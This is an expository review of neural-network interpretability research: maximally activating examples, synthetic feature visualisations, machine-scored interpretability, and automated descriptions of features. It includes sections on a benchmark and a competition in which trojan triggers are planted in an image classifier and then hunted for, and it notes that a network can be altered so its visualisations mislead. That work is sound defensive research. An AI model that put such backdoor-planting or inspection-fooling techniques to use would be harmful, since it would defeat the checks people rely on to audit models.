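The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections, but the sample was small. The paper reports 25 neurons, yet its counts for the four collections add up to only 25 sets, so the annotators either judged fewer neurons or saw most of them in only some of the collections.

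Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a coherent set of top examples is poor evidence that a neuron has its own meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations and form clusters, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore come from one cluster, and from a different cluster in each collection. People's readiness to see patterns adds to the effect. One of the six annotators recorded 1.6 patterns per direction, while another recorded 0.56.

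Some meanings did hold across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. The count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four. By chance, this would happen for 2/5!, or 1.7%, of pairs in one collection and almost none in all four. BERT's neurons therefore carry some general information, but it appears as a trend over the whole range of activation, so someone who sees only the top ten sentences can easily miss it.

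The effect may be weaker in image networks, since random combinations of AlexNet's units detected far fewer visual concepts than the units themselves. But most experiments with reference images took both the examples and the query images from ImageNet, so their scores measure how well people predict responses to other ImageNet photographs. People might do much worse with drawings or medical scans.

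### Planted associations

It is hard to test whether synthetic examples reveal patterns that a dataset lacks, because nobody has a list of what a network has learned. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting the patterns themselves. They altered a small share of the ImageNet training photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on them for two more rounds, until it had learned 12 false associations. Security researchers call such an association a trojan. Each has a trigger that makes the network give a particular wrong answer:

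- Four triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four are visual styles that cover the whole photograph. With the texture of elephant skin, the network answers "ice cream".
- Four are objects that occur naturally in photographs. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

The pasted pictures worked in 92% to 98% of cases and the styles in 82% to 100%, but the natural objects in only 31% to 43%.

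The researchers then applied nine methods for finding triggers, none of which needed photographs known to contain one. Each method supplied ten images per association. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

| Method | What people saw | Result |
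|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, Fourier version, for the output unit and for ten units inside the network | Images optimised from noise | Among the worst |
| TABOR | A reconstructed trigger, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization with a small network that draws the image, for the output unit | Optimised images | Among the best |
| The same, for ten units inside the network | Optimised images | Worse than for the output unit |
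| Adversarial patches | Patches optimised to change the network's answer | Fairly successful |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Patches made with an image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Pieces of real photographs that resemble synthetic patches in their activations | Among the best |
| All nine together | 90 images | 49% correct |

No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for the styles. The 49% for the combined display comes from *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the invitation to a contest based on the benchmark. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, the share *u* who did recognise it follows from

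0.49 = u + (1 − u)/8

which gives about 42%.

The first two-choice experiments used the Fourier version to make their synthetic examples. Those examples raised accuracy well above chance, but the Fourier version gave people hardly any useful information here. This failure does not apply to all optimised images, since storing the image in a different way moved the same output unit from the worst group to the best.

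Images of units inside the network were less useful than images of the output unit, even though Casper and colleagues had picked the ten internal units that contributed most to the wrong answer. They take this as a sign that single internal units reveal little about a network's overall behaviour. So even if an internal unit scores highly in the two-choice task, its examples may not help people find a fault.

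### The comparison with tools that need a dataset

The study also tested 16 tools that produce saliency maps. The researchers gave these tools an advantage by supplying photographs that already contained a pasted trigger. They measured, pixel by pixel, how well each map matched the trigger's true position. Many of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records the effect, did so consistently.

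Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis does "more with less", because it needs no photographs of the trigger. But its results are hard to compare with those of the saliency tools, because the study scored saliency tools by a correlation between pixels and synthetic images by people's answers. People also have little need for a saliency map when they can already see the trigger, such as a smiley emoji pasted onto a wallet.

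No group in the study saw ordinary maximally activating photographs, so the benchmark does not measure the advantage of synthetic images over natural examples. That advantage may be small when the trigger is an everyday object. The benchmark supports only the claim that synthetic images can expose some patterns that no available photograph contains.

### The 2024 competition

The contest, which ended in March 2024, asked for a new method that would beat 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries, and the one by Yun and colleagues set a new record. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the entry by Moore and colleagues second, Nicolson's third, and Tagade and Rumbelow's fourth.

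The winning method trains an image generator to produce patches that push the network towards the wrong answer, with a penalty for patches that look like that answer. Without the penalty, a search for what makes the network output "cicada" may just produce pictures of cicadas. The method also looks for differences between the altered network and a clean one.

Nicolson's entry gave people words instead of images. Its method, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), starts from a list of concepts written by a language model. It converts each concept into a direction in the network's activations and measures how much a small step in that direction would change the score of an output category. People saw the five concepts to which the altered network was most sensitive relative to a clean one. Learning the conversion still requires photographs, but they do not have to show the trigger. A demonstration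 on an ordinary ResNet-50 used 20% of ImageNet's training set.

Entrants could also search for four secret associations using any method. A spoon made the network answer "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". Yun and colleagues and Nicolson found all four, Moore and colleagues and Tagade and Rumbelow found three each, and a fifth entrant, who used SNAFUE, found one. The entrants were specialists who knew there was something to find, so their guesses show what the tools can do when experts use them.

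The SNAFUE entry wrongly proposed boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag" and a barrel as the trigger for "drum". Both are sensible associations that the network may well have learned from its ordinary training. Tagade and Rumbelow met the same problem when they maximised a category's score directly. The category's strong natural features tended to crowd out the planted one, and still did to some extent after they changed the objective. Synthetic and natural examples can thus both hide a weak or rare pattern, because they favour whatever activates the unit most.

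By the end of the competition, several methods had helped people find the pasted pictures and the natural objects, but the styles were still hard to find. Real faults may be harder to find than any of these, because planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong association. The two entries that found every secret trigger could also compare the altered network with a clean one, which isn't possible for someone looking for a fault in an ordinary network.

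In ordinary networks, there is also no known answer against which to check a proposed trigger. *DISTIL* (2025), which reconstructs triggers without data using an image generator, points out that earlier methods offer no assurance that a proposed trigger is the real one. The reconstructed pattern may be only an adversarial perturbation, a change that flips the network's answer but that nobody planted. A synthetic image can therefore show a real weakness of the network that has no bearing on its behaviour with photographs.

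### Does the network process both types alike?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tests this worry with a measurement. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same channels on the way to the output as a photograph of a cat.

They tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, because each of these stands for one known category. A comparison of all 1,000 categories would have taken some 1,800 years of computing time, so they chose ten at random and made ten synthetic images for each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, and put the average on a scale with two fixed points:

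similarity = (S − D) / (C − D)

S is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same category. C is the correlation between two photographs of the same category, and D is the correlation between photographs of different categories. A value of 1 means that the network processes a synthetic cat and a real cat as similarly as two real cats. A value of 0 means that it processes them no more similarly than a real cat and an aeroplane.

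The similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low values extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a useful synthetic image of a cat should resemble a cat. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image need not have the colours and edges of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

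That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A synthetic image is meant to leave out most of what a photograph contains, such as the sofa under the cat, so the two should differ in many channels. A correlation over a whole layer gives little weight to the few channels that matter most for the category. The scale can also magnify small differences, because the researchers excluded a layer only if C and D were less than 0.01 apart. Even so, a good picture of a cat should score clearly above 0 in the middle layers, so the low values there are a serious reason to doubt this method of making images. The test covered only one network and its output units, so it does not show how well synthetic images would work for units in the middle of a network.

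Natural examples pass the check automatically because they are photographs, but passing is not enough to make an explanation reliable. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images are unrelated to its normal behaviour. They recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### What the extremes can prove

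The same paper examines whether a better method of synthesis could remove the problem. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for image x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a person knows the images with the lowest and highest activation, x_min and x_max, and their activations, f_min and f_max. The person uses some rule to predict f(x) for every other image.

One rule needs no understanding at all. A person who always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than

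(f_max − f_min) / 2

By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any unit, another function has exactly the same extremes and gives the rule a maximum error at least this large.

A case with a single input shows why. Suppose the activation has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1. Another starts to climb at x = 0.2 and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. At x = 0.5, the correct answer is 0 for the first function and 1 for the second, but the person has the same information about both. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by half the range in each case, and any other prediction is wrong by more in one of them. The person can't even tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, which is an easier task.

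Knowing that the function belongs to a neural network does not help, because a large enough network can compute both. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of stronger assumptions:

| What the person knows about the function | Do the extremes guarantee useful predictions? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its errors | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No |
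| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards everywhere) | No, though the guaranteed minimum error falls to a quarter of the range |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Only for telling which extreme is closer, and only if the limit is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | Not in general |
| It is a straight-line function of one input, or constant | Yes, exactly |

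The theorem also applies to natural examples. Two functions can share the same five or ten highest points and still behave differently near those points. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer photographs, nor is it evidence that synthetic images usually mislead.

The theorem's standard is also very strict, because it uses the largest error on any possible input, including images that look like static. A person could be right about nearly every photograph and still fail. Geirhos and colleagues write that other measures of error would give similar results, with constants that depend on the number of inputs. For an image with 150,528 adjustable numbers, those constants could make the guarantee very weak. The theorem also covers every function of a given kind, and the researchers leave open whether training on photographs produces mostly well-behaved ones.

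The researchers did test one prediction of the theory, that people should find simpler functions easier to understand. For 84 InceptionV1 units with human scores from the 2023 study of nine networks, they measured how sharply the optimisation path bends when it starts from a strongly activating photograph. Units with straighter paths tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between bending and score (p = 0.001). The relationship was modest and clearest for the first few steps, and the researchers call it preliminary.

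### Good predictions from an incomplete account

People in the two-choice task predict activations from extreme examples, which seems to contradict the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues respond that a person's way of reading the examples can happen to suit a particular unit. For every unit where it works, there is another function with the same examples for which it fails, and the person cannot tell from the examples which of the two they are seeing.

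In the experiments, researchers drew most of the units at random, and people were usually right. Units whose examples naturally suggest the wrong interpretation therefore cannot be the norm in these networks, at least near the extremes. Accuracy fell steeply with less extreme photographs, so the results offer much less assurance there.

A participant can predict a unit's responses correctly without learning everything that activates it. For example, the researchers trained the output unit for "cicada" to respond to forks as well, by relabelling about one training photograph in 1,500. If forks are equally common among the 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 contain one. The trigger works in 31% of cases, or about ten photographs. The same set has 50 photographs of cicadas, so the nine strongest examples would probably all show cicadas, as would a query image from the next few ranks. A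 participant could answer every trial correctly and never learn about the forks, which would make their predictions wrong for only about ten of the 50,000 photographs. A researcher who looked further down the ranking might still find the forks.

Pasting the smiley emoji into a picture makes the network classify it as "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases. If no photograph in the dataset contains the emoji, someone who thinks the "bullfrog" unit responds only to bullfrogs won't find this counterexample there, however many photographs they look at.

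## Can software stand in for the human judges?

Zimmermann and colleagues paid people to judge 767 units for the IMI dataset, but a single network often has tens of thousands. They later scored 835 networks with a program that measures how alike pictures look and uses the result to estimate how often people would choose correctly in the two-choice task. They call this estimate the Machine Interpretability Score.

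### From similarity to a score

The program works through the same kind of trial as a participant. It builds 20 trials for each unit from the ImageNet training photographs.

It compares two pictures using DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines several vision networks. The networks convert each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. DreamSim's developers fine-tuned the networks on people's judgments of which pictures look alike.

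Let q⁺ be the query image that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the other one, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the maximally and minimally activating examples. For each query image and each group of examples, the program calculates s(q, E), the average similarity between the query image and the nine examples. It then takes two differences:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

In an easy trial, q⁺ looks more like the maximally activating examples, so Δ₊ is positive, and q⁻ looks more like the minimally activating ones, so Δ₋ is negative. The gap between them determines the estimated probability of a correct choice:

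p = σ( (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 0.16 ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, the same as guessing. The unit's score is the average of p over its 20 trials.

Suppose the unit responds to fur, and the average similarities in one trial are:

| Query image | To the maximally activating examples | To the minimally activating examples |
|---|---|---|
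| Terrier (q⁺) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Swimming pool (q⁻) | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Then Δ₊ = 0.20 and Δ₋ = −0.10, so the gap is 0.30 and

p = σ(0.30 / 0.16) = σ(1.875) ≈ 0.87

The paper's printed formula multiplies the gap by 0.16, which must be a mistake. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit every score to σ(0.64), or about 0.65. Yet the paper reports average scores of 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 instead would give a score of 0.99 for a gap of about 0.74.

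Zimmermann and colleagues chose the constant so that the scores of a random 5% of the IMI units covered roughly the same range as people's scores. They fitted no other number, so they had little room to tailor the score to the dataset. But because they fitted the constant to match the range of people's scores, the program's similar range is not independent evidence that it works.

The program averages probabilities instead of counting correct choices. A unit with a gap of 0.15 in every trial would always lead to the right choice, but its score would be only 0.72. Averaging helps separate units that would otherwise all score 100%.

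### Agreement with people

The program's scores for single IMI units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by random error in the human answers. Dividing 0.80 by 0.82 gives an estimated correlation of 0.98 with human scores free of that error. The limit is approximate because the researchers estimated it by simulating new answers from the measured scores, which already contain random error.

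When they averaged the scores over whole networks, the correlation rose to 0.98, which they call strong evidence that the score is valid. But the comparison has 14 points for nine networks, because IMI includes two of the networks at several levels of difficulty. People scored around 80% on all nine networks at the easy level and much lower at the harder levels. Much of the correlation therefore probably reflects task difficulty rather than differences between networks.

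A comparison of similarity measures supports this suspicion. In an earlier version of the work, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, also tried two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS:

| Similarity measure | Correlation for single units | Correlation for the 14 averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
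| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

LPIPS predicts people's scores for single units poorly but predicts the averages as well as DreamSim does, so predicting averages is not a demanding test.

The most convincing test used units that people had not yet judged. The researchers used the program to score every such unit in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In each network, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the two-choice task for these units. People scored highest on the units predicted to be easiest and lowest on those predicted to be hardest, with the random IMI units in between. Their scores were also close to the predicted values.

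The predictions came before the answers, so this experiment could have refuted the score. It shows that the program can find units that people will understand very well or hardly at all from photographs. The correlation on the new data was 0.85, which is not comparable with the earlier 0.80 because sampling from the two ends of a range raises the correlation. The experiment does not show how well the program distinguishes a unit at 80% from one at 85%.

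The program compares the overall appearance of whole photographs without working out what a unit responds to, yet it predicts people's scores almost as well as random error allows. For the unit that responds to feathers, for example, it would score well by matching birds with birds. Participants could therefore get the scores they do by judging overall resemblance alone, although they may do more.

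### The elimination shortcut in the formula

The program uses the same minimally activating examples that let participants answer by elimination, and rearranging its formula shows how much they contribute:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺) ] + [ s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻) ]

The left bracket depends only on the maximally activating examples, and the right bracket only on the minimally activating ones. Both have the same weight. In the terrier trial, the left bracket is 0.17 and the right bracket is 0.13.

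Suppose that the maximally activating examples are a jumble and both query images have a similarity of 0.25 to them. The minimally activating examples all show corn. The wrong query image also shows corn and has a similarity of 0.50 to them, while the correct one has a similarity of 0.20. The left bracket is zero and the right one is 0.30, so the program gives this trial the same p as the fur trial, 0.87, although the maximally activating examples contributed nothing.

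The score is therefore fully vulnerable to the shortcut. In their appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues list finding a common pattern in the minimally activating examples as one of two strategies for the task, and they do not treat it as a flaw. The score's agreement with people's scores does not remove the problem, since the participants could use the same shortcut.

Differences in baseline matter most when comparing networks. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, the baselines of two networks differed by about six points. The average machine scores of all 835 networks lie within about 11 points of each other, so a six-point difference could move a network far up or down the ranking.

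Software makes it easy to check how much a network's rank depends on elimination. A program could calculate the score from the left bracket alone, with a newly fitted constant, or repeat the control for every network with photographs from the middle of each unit's range. Neither check would require more computation on the networks than the original score does. If a network's rank hardly changed, it would depend little on elimination.

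### What 835 networks showed

On a single graphics processor, scoring all the units of one network takes less than an hour on average, and the whole comparison took about 1,000 hours. The researchers estimate that having people judge the same 70 million units would have cost over a billion dollars. Nearly all the networks came from timm, a public library of vision models, and all had at least some training on ImageNet.

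The correlation between accuracy and score is −0.54 in the paper's plot and −0.5 in its text, so accuracy accounts for less than a third of the variation in score between networks. The 835 networks are not independent observations, because the library contains many versions of the same designs.

Individual networks show that high accuracy does not require a much lower score:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Machine score |
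|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02, small version | 85.7% | 0.890 |

The ResNet-50 in the table is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, yet its score is only 0.007 lower. The overall trend may therefore result more from how people have built and trained accurate networks than from a conflict between accuracy and interpretability.

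In the networks whose units differed most, the very hard units formed a group of their own, and the distribution of scores had two peaks. One peak resembled the distribution in other networks, and the other lay just above 0.5, where the program can hardly do better than guess. If 80% of a network's units average 0.90 and the rest average 0.55, the network scores

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.83

which is near the bottom of the ranking, even though most of its units are as easy as those of the best networks. For someone who wants to study a particular unit, the network's average is then a poor guide.

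Colin and colleagues link these hard units to superposition, which is plausible. But some of the units may instead be hard because they depend on where things are in the image, which is not obvious from a set of whole photographs. All four published examples come from ResMLP and gMixer networks, which use neither convolution nor transformer attention, and three of the four are in layers that combine information from different positions in the image.

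The type of layer made a small but significant difference. Linear and convolutional layers scored higher than the normalisation layers that rescale their outputs. The resolution of the input images made no visible difference.

A layer's relative width only weakly predicts its score. For linear and convolutional layers, the paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two, but this figure comes from five group averages. Across individual layers, the correlation was 0.26, so width accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. For depth, the correlation fell from 0.85 across 30 group averages to 0.38 across individual layers. The averages show a real trend, but choosing a wide layer is an unreliable way to find clear units.

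### Scores before and during training

The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through the ImageNet photographs and scored its units after each pass. The average score was already above chance before training. It jumped to about 0.93 after one pass and then slowly declined, while the network's accuracy kept improving.

An untrained network has random weights, so its units have not learned to detect anything, but they still respond more to some images than to others. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, which photographs activated these units most and least depended heavily on colour. If a unit's random weights make it respond more strongly to blue, for example, the maximally activating examples and the correct query image will all be bluish, and the program can match them by colour.

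A person could also learn that such a unit responds to blue and predict its activation, so this is not exactly an error. But it means that a score above 50% is not evidence that the unit learned a feature. To support a claim about learning, a researcher would have to compare a unit's score with its score before training. In the ResNet-50, the early layers showed no improvement at first, and most of the increase came from later layers, so a high score in an early layer may have little to do with training.

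The researchers suggest that the decline occurs because a network can improve fastest at the start by learning simple detectors of colours and shapes, which it later replaces with more complex detectors that are harder to understand. A detector for blue, for example, helps early on because blue in an image makes a fish slightly more likely. The published examples fit this account, since units whose scores fell sharply had clear visual themes after the first round and less clear ones after the last. However, the researchers picked these units because their scores had fallen, and they studied the training of only one network.

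It is less certain which layers account for the jump. In the earlier version, Zimmermann and colleagues attributed most of it to the last normalisation layer in each block of the network, but in the later version they found no general difference between normalisation and convolutional layers.

### Indices that compare a unit's examples with one another

A program can also skip the two-choice task and ask only whether a unit's strongest images look alike. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an interpretability index of this kind:

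index = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over all pairs of the five most activating images

There are no minimally activating examples here, so elimination cannot raise the index. It also penalises polysemantic units more directly. If three of the five images show cats and two show cars, only four of the ten pairs match. With a similarity of 0.6 for matching pairs and 0.2 for the others, the index is

(4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.36

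compared with 0.6 for five cats. The same unit could do well on the Machine Interpretability Score, provided that both cats and cars look different from its minimally activating images.

Klindt and colleagues tested whether their similarity measure, LPIPS, reflected human judgment by having a program do the two-choice task on trials that people had already judged. The program picked the query image most similar to any one of the nine maximally activating examples. This rule is arguably better than averaging over all nine when a unit responds to both cats and cars, because a photograph of a cat only has to resemble the other cats.

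Klindt and colleagues compared the program's choices with people's on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50 and was weaker in later ones. LPIPS compares fairly low-level visual structure, so it may miss that two very different photographs both show musical instruments. They therefore restricted their main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images.

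There, they grouped images with similar activations and treated each group as a direction in the layer. The directions had higher index values than single neurons and features from a sparse autoencoder. This is not very surprising, because the method groups images that the network represents similarly, and the index is higher when images look similar. Directions also had an advantage over single neurons in untrained networks, so the advantage does not show that training had hidden clear features among the neurons.

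Because the index needs only images and responses, it also works on brain recordings. Klindt and colleagues applied it to recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and again found that combinations of sites gave more coherent sets of images than single sites.

Both programs compare whole photographs, which may have little in common apart from a small object. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, deal with this by cropping. For each unit, they collect highly activating images, cut away the parts that contributed almost nothing to the activation, and use a network such as CLIP to convert each remaining patch into a vector F(x). The unit's representation is the average of its *m* vectors:

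v = [ F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₘ) ] / m

With ImageNet photographs, 30 patches were enough for a stable average. SemanticLens uses these vectors to measure a unit's clarity, its polysemanticity, and its redundancy with other units. The average alone would not be enough, because the average of cat and car vectors lies between the two and may represent neither.

Cropping credits a unit for detecting a consistent detail, such as a wheel, in varied scenes, but the result depends on finding the right part of each image. Dreyer and colleagues had no suitable version of their cropping method for vision transformers, so they used enlarged activation maps instead. CLIP was trained on captions, so it may place a zebra and a striped shirt far apart, which would give a unit that detects stripes too little credit. DreamSim or LPIPS might capture the similarity in stripes but miss a shared meaning, so no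 single similarity measure is likely to suit every layer.

### Training for a high score

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to be interpretable by optimising a measure like theirs. They also warn that such networks might score highly but still be hard for people to understand, and that users might then trust them too much.

Their training run shows how this could happen. The score peaked after a single round, when the ResNet-50 was still much less accurate than it later became. Training a network to raise the score could therefore push it back towards simple detectors of colour and shape, and the score would not fall if a layer contained a thousand copies of the same detector. A researcher would need to check that the network still performed its task well and that its units detected different patterns.

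*AutoPsych*, a conference abstract by Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), proposes two measures, one of interpretability and one of variety. In both, a similarity metric such as DreamSim or LPIPS does an odd-one-out task in place of a person. The interpretability measure tests whether the inputs that most activate a unit are consistent with one another. The variety measure compares units to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of them covers. In principle, a layer in which every unit responds to the same shade of blue would score well on interpretability and badly on variety. The abstract reports no results for either measure.

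## How do example sets shape written descriptions of features?

Nobody can look through the examples for millions of dictionary features, so researchers summarize each feature's examples in a short written description. They choose a set of examples, have a person or a language model describe what the examples share, and test whether the description predicts the feature's responses to new inputs.

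Much of this work concerns language models, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). A feature has an activation for every token. An example is a short passage of text, usually with marks around the tokens that activate the feature.

### One feature, two descriptions

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded feature activations over ten million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to the language model Llama 3.1 70B, marking the active tokens and listing their activations. The model then wrote a short description. They estimate that describing a million features this way costs about $200.

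Llama gave two quite different descriptions of one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. It described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, when given the passages that activated the feature most strongly. When given passages from the whole range of activation, it described words for separation in space or time, such as buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series.

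To test the descriptions, a language model had to say which new passages activated the feature. It was right 93% of the time with the broader description and 74% of the time with the narrower one. Suppose half the passages activated the feature, and the narrower description never led the model to accept one that did not. Then

0.74 = (share of activating passages recognised + 1) / 2

so the model recognised only 48% of the activating passages. The strongest passages suggested a concept, but the feature seems to respond partly to a string of letters.

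For another feature, the wider range made the description worse. Given the strongest passages, Llama described text about food, especially leftovers, and this description was right 89% of the time. Given the wider sample, it wrote a vague description about tokens near prepositions and articles, which was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

### Scoring by simulation and by detection

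The older way to score a description is simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 described neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. A language model acting as the simulator then received only the description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predicted ones â:

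r = covariance(a, â) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of â)

OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. A low score may mean that the neuron has no single meaning, that the description is wrong, or that the simulator applied it badly.

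A description with a high score can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether a neuron responds to all texts that mention the described concept, and only to those. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

Paulo and colleagues used simpler tests. In detection, the test used for the buffer feature, a language model judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, and it includes passages that do not activate the feature, which simulation has often left out.

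Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right token, which detection doesn't. The model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. The two scores can differ widely. One feature's description, which mentioned verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90% in fuzzing but 43% in detection because it identified the right kind of word without saying where such words activate the feature.

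### The strongest examples or a wider range

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features. They tested each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. The table gives median scores, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is a score that takes less compute. It measures the similarity between vectors that a small language model produces for the description and the passage.

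| Examples used for the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread evenly over activation levels | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A wider range of examples raised the median score by two to four points in fuzzing and detection, about as much as showing 40 examples instead of 10. Descriptions from the strongest examples scored best on vector similarity. The average effect is therefore small, but the choice of examples changed the detection score by 19 points for the buffer feature and by 35 points in the opposite direction for the food feature. A researcher could write a description from each set of examples and keep the one that scores better on separate passages.

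The gain would have disappeared if the researchers had tested only on strong activations. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. A description can therefore look accurate just because the test passages have activations similar in strength to those in the examples.

Some features are hard to describe from any set of activating passages. One feature made Gemma produce words associated with reputation, but the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues describe such features by their effect on the model's output.

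### Fifteen images and three annotators

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used human descriptions of image features to build a system called MILAN. They took the 15 images that most activated each unit and highlighted the regions where its activation was above its 99th percentile. Three online workers per unit each wrote one sentence about what the highlighted regions showed. Workers described about 20,000 units from seven networks.

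MILAN learns from these sentences how likely a person is to write description *d* for a set of images *E*, and how likely *d* is for any unit at all. It then looks for the description that maximises

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that people use for many units.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the wording of two texts. For each figure in the last column, they trained MILAN without descriptions from the network being evaluated.

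| Network and training images | Agreement between annotators | Agreement of MILAN with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The annotators' agreement was low, partly because people can express the same idea in different words, but some descriptions also differed in meaning. For one unit, the three annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may fit the 15 images, but only the second clearly implies that the unit would respond to a pencil. For another unit, all three annotators mentioned the legs of animals.

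A program that learns to write a typical description can agree with each annotator more than the annotators agree with one another, so MILAN's higher agreement doesn't mean that it describes the units better than people do. The comparison, which Hernandez and colleagues call a sanity check, also tests only whether MILAN describes the images as people would, not whether its descriptions predict activations.

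The researchers also tested one of MILAN's descriptions on new images. MILAN had described a unit as responding to both animals and vehicles, and the unit strongly influenced the output "amphibian". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". This is a single selected case, but it did test the description, because the network could have given a different output.

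### Near misses

One unit in the MILAN study responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. To identify this condition, a viewer needs to see images of grass without animals as well as images that activate the unit. The images without animals are near misses, inputs that resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature.

The research group EleutherAI gives a similar example from language, in which a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. More activating examples can correct the narrow description, but only a passage that contains "stop" without activating the feature can correct the broad one.

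Random inactive passages are a poor substitute because they rarely contain the word "stop". For the same reason, a description that says only "the word stop" could get a nearly perfect detection score if all the inactive test passages are random. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest taking harder passages from features with similar directions.

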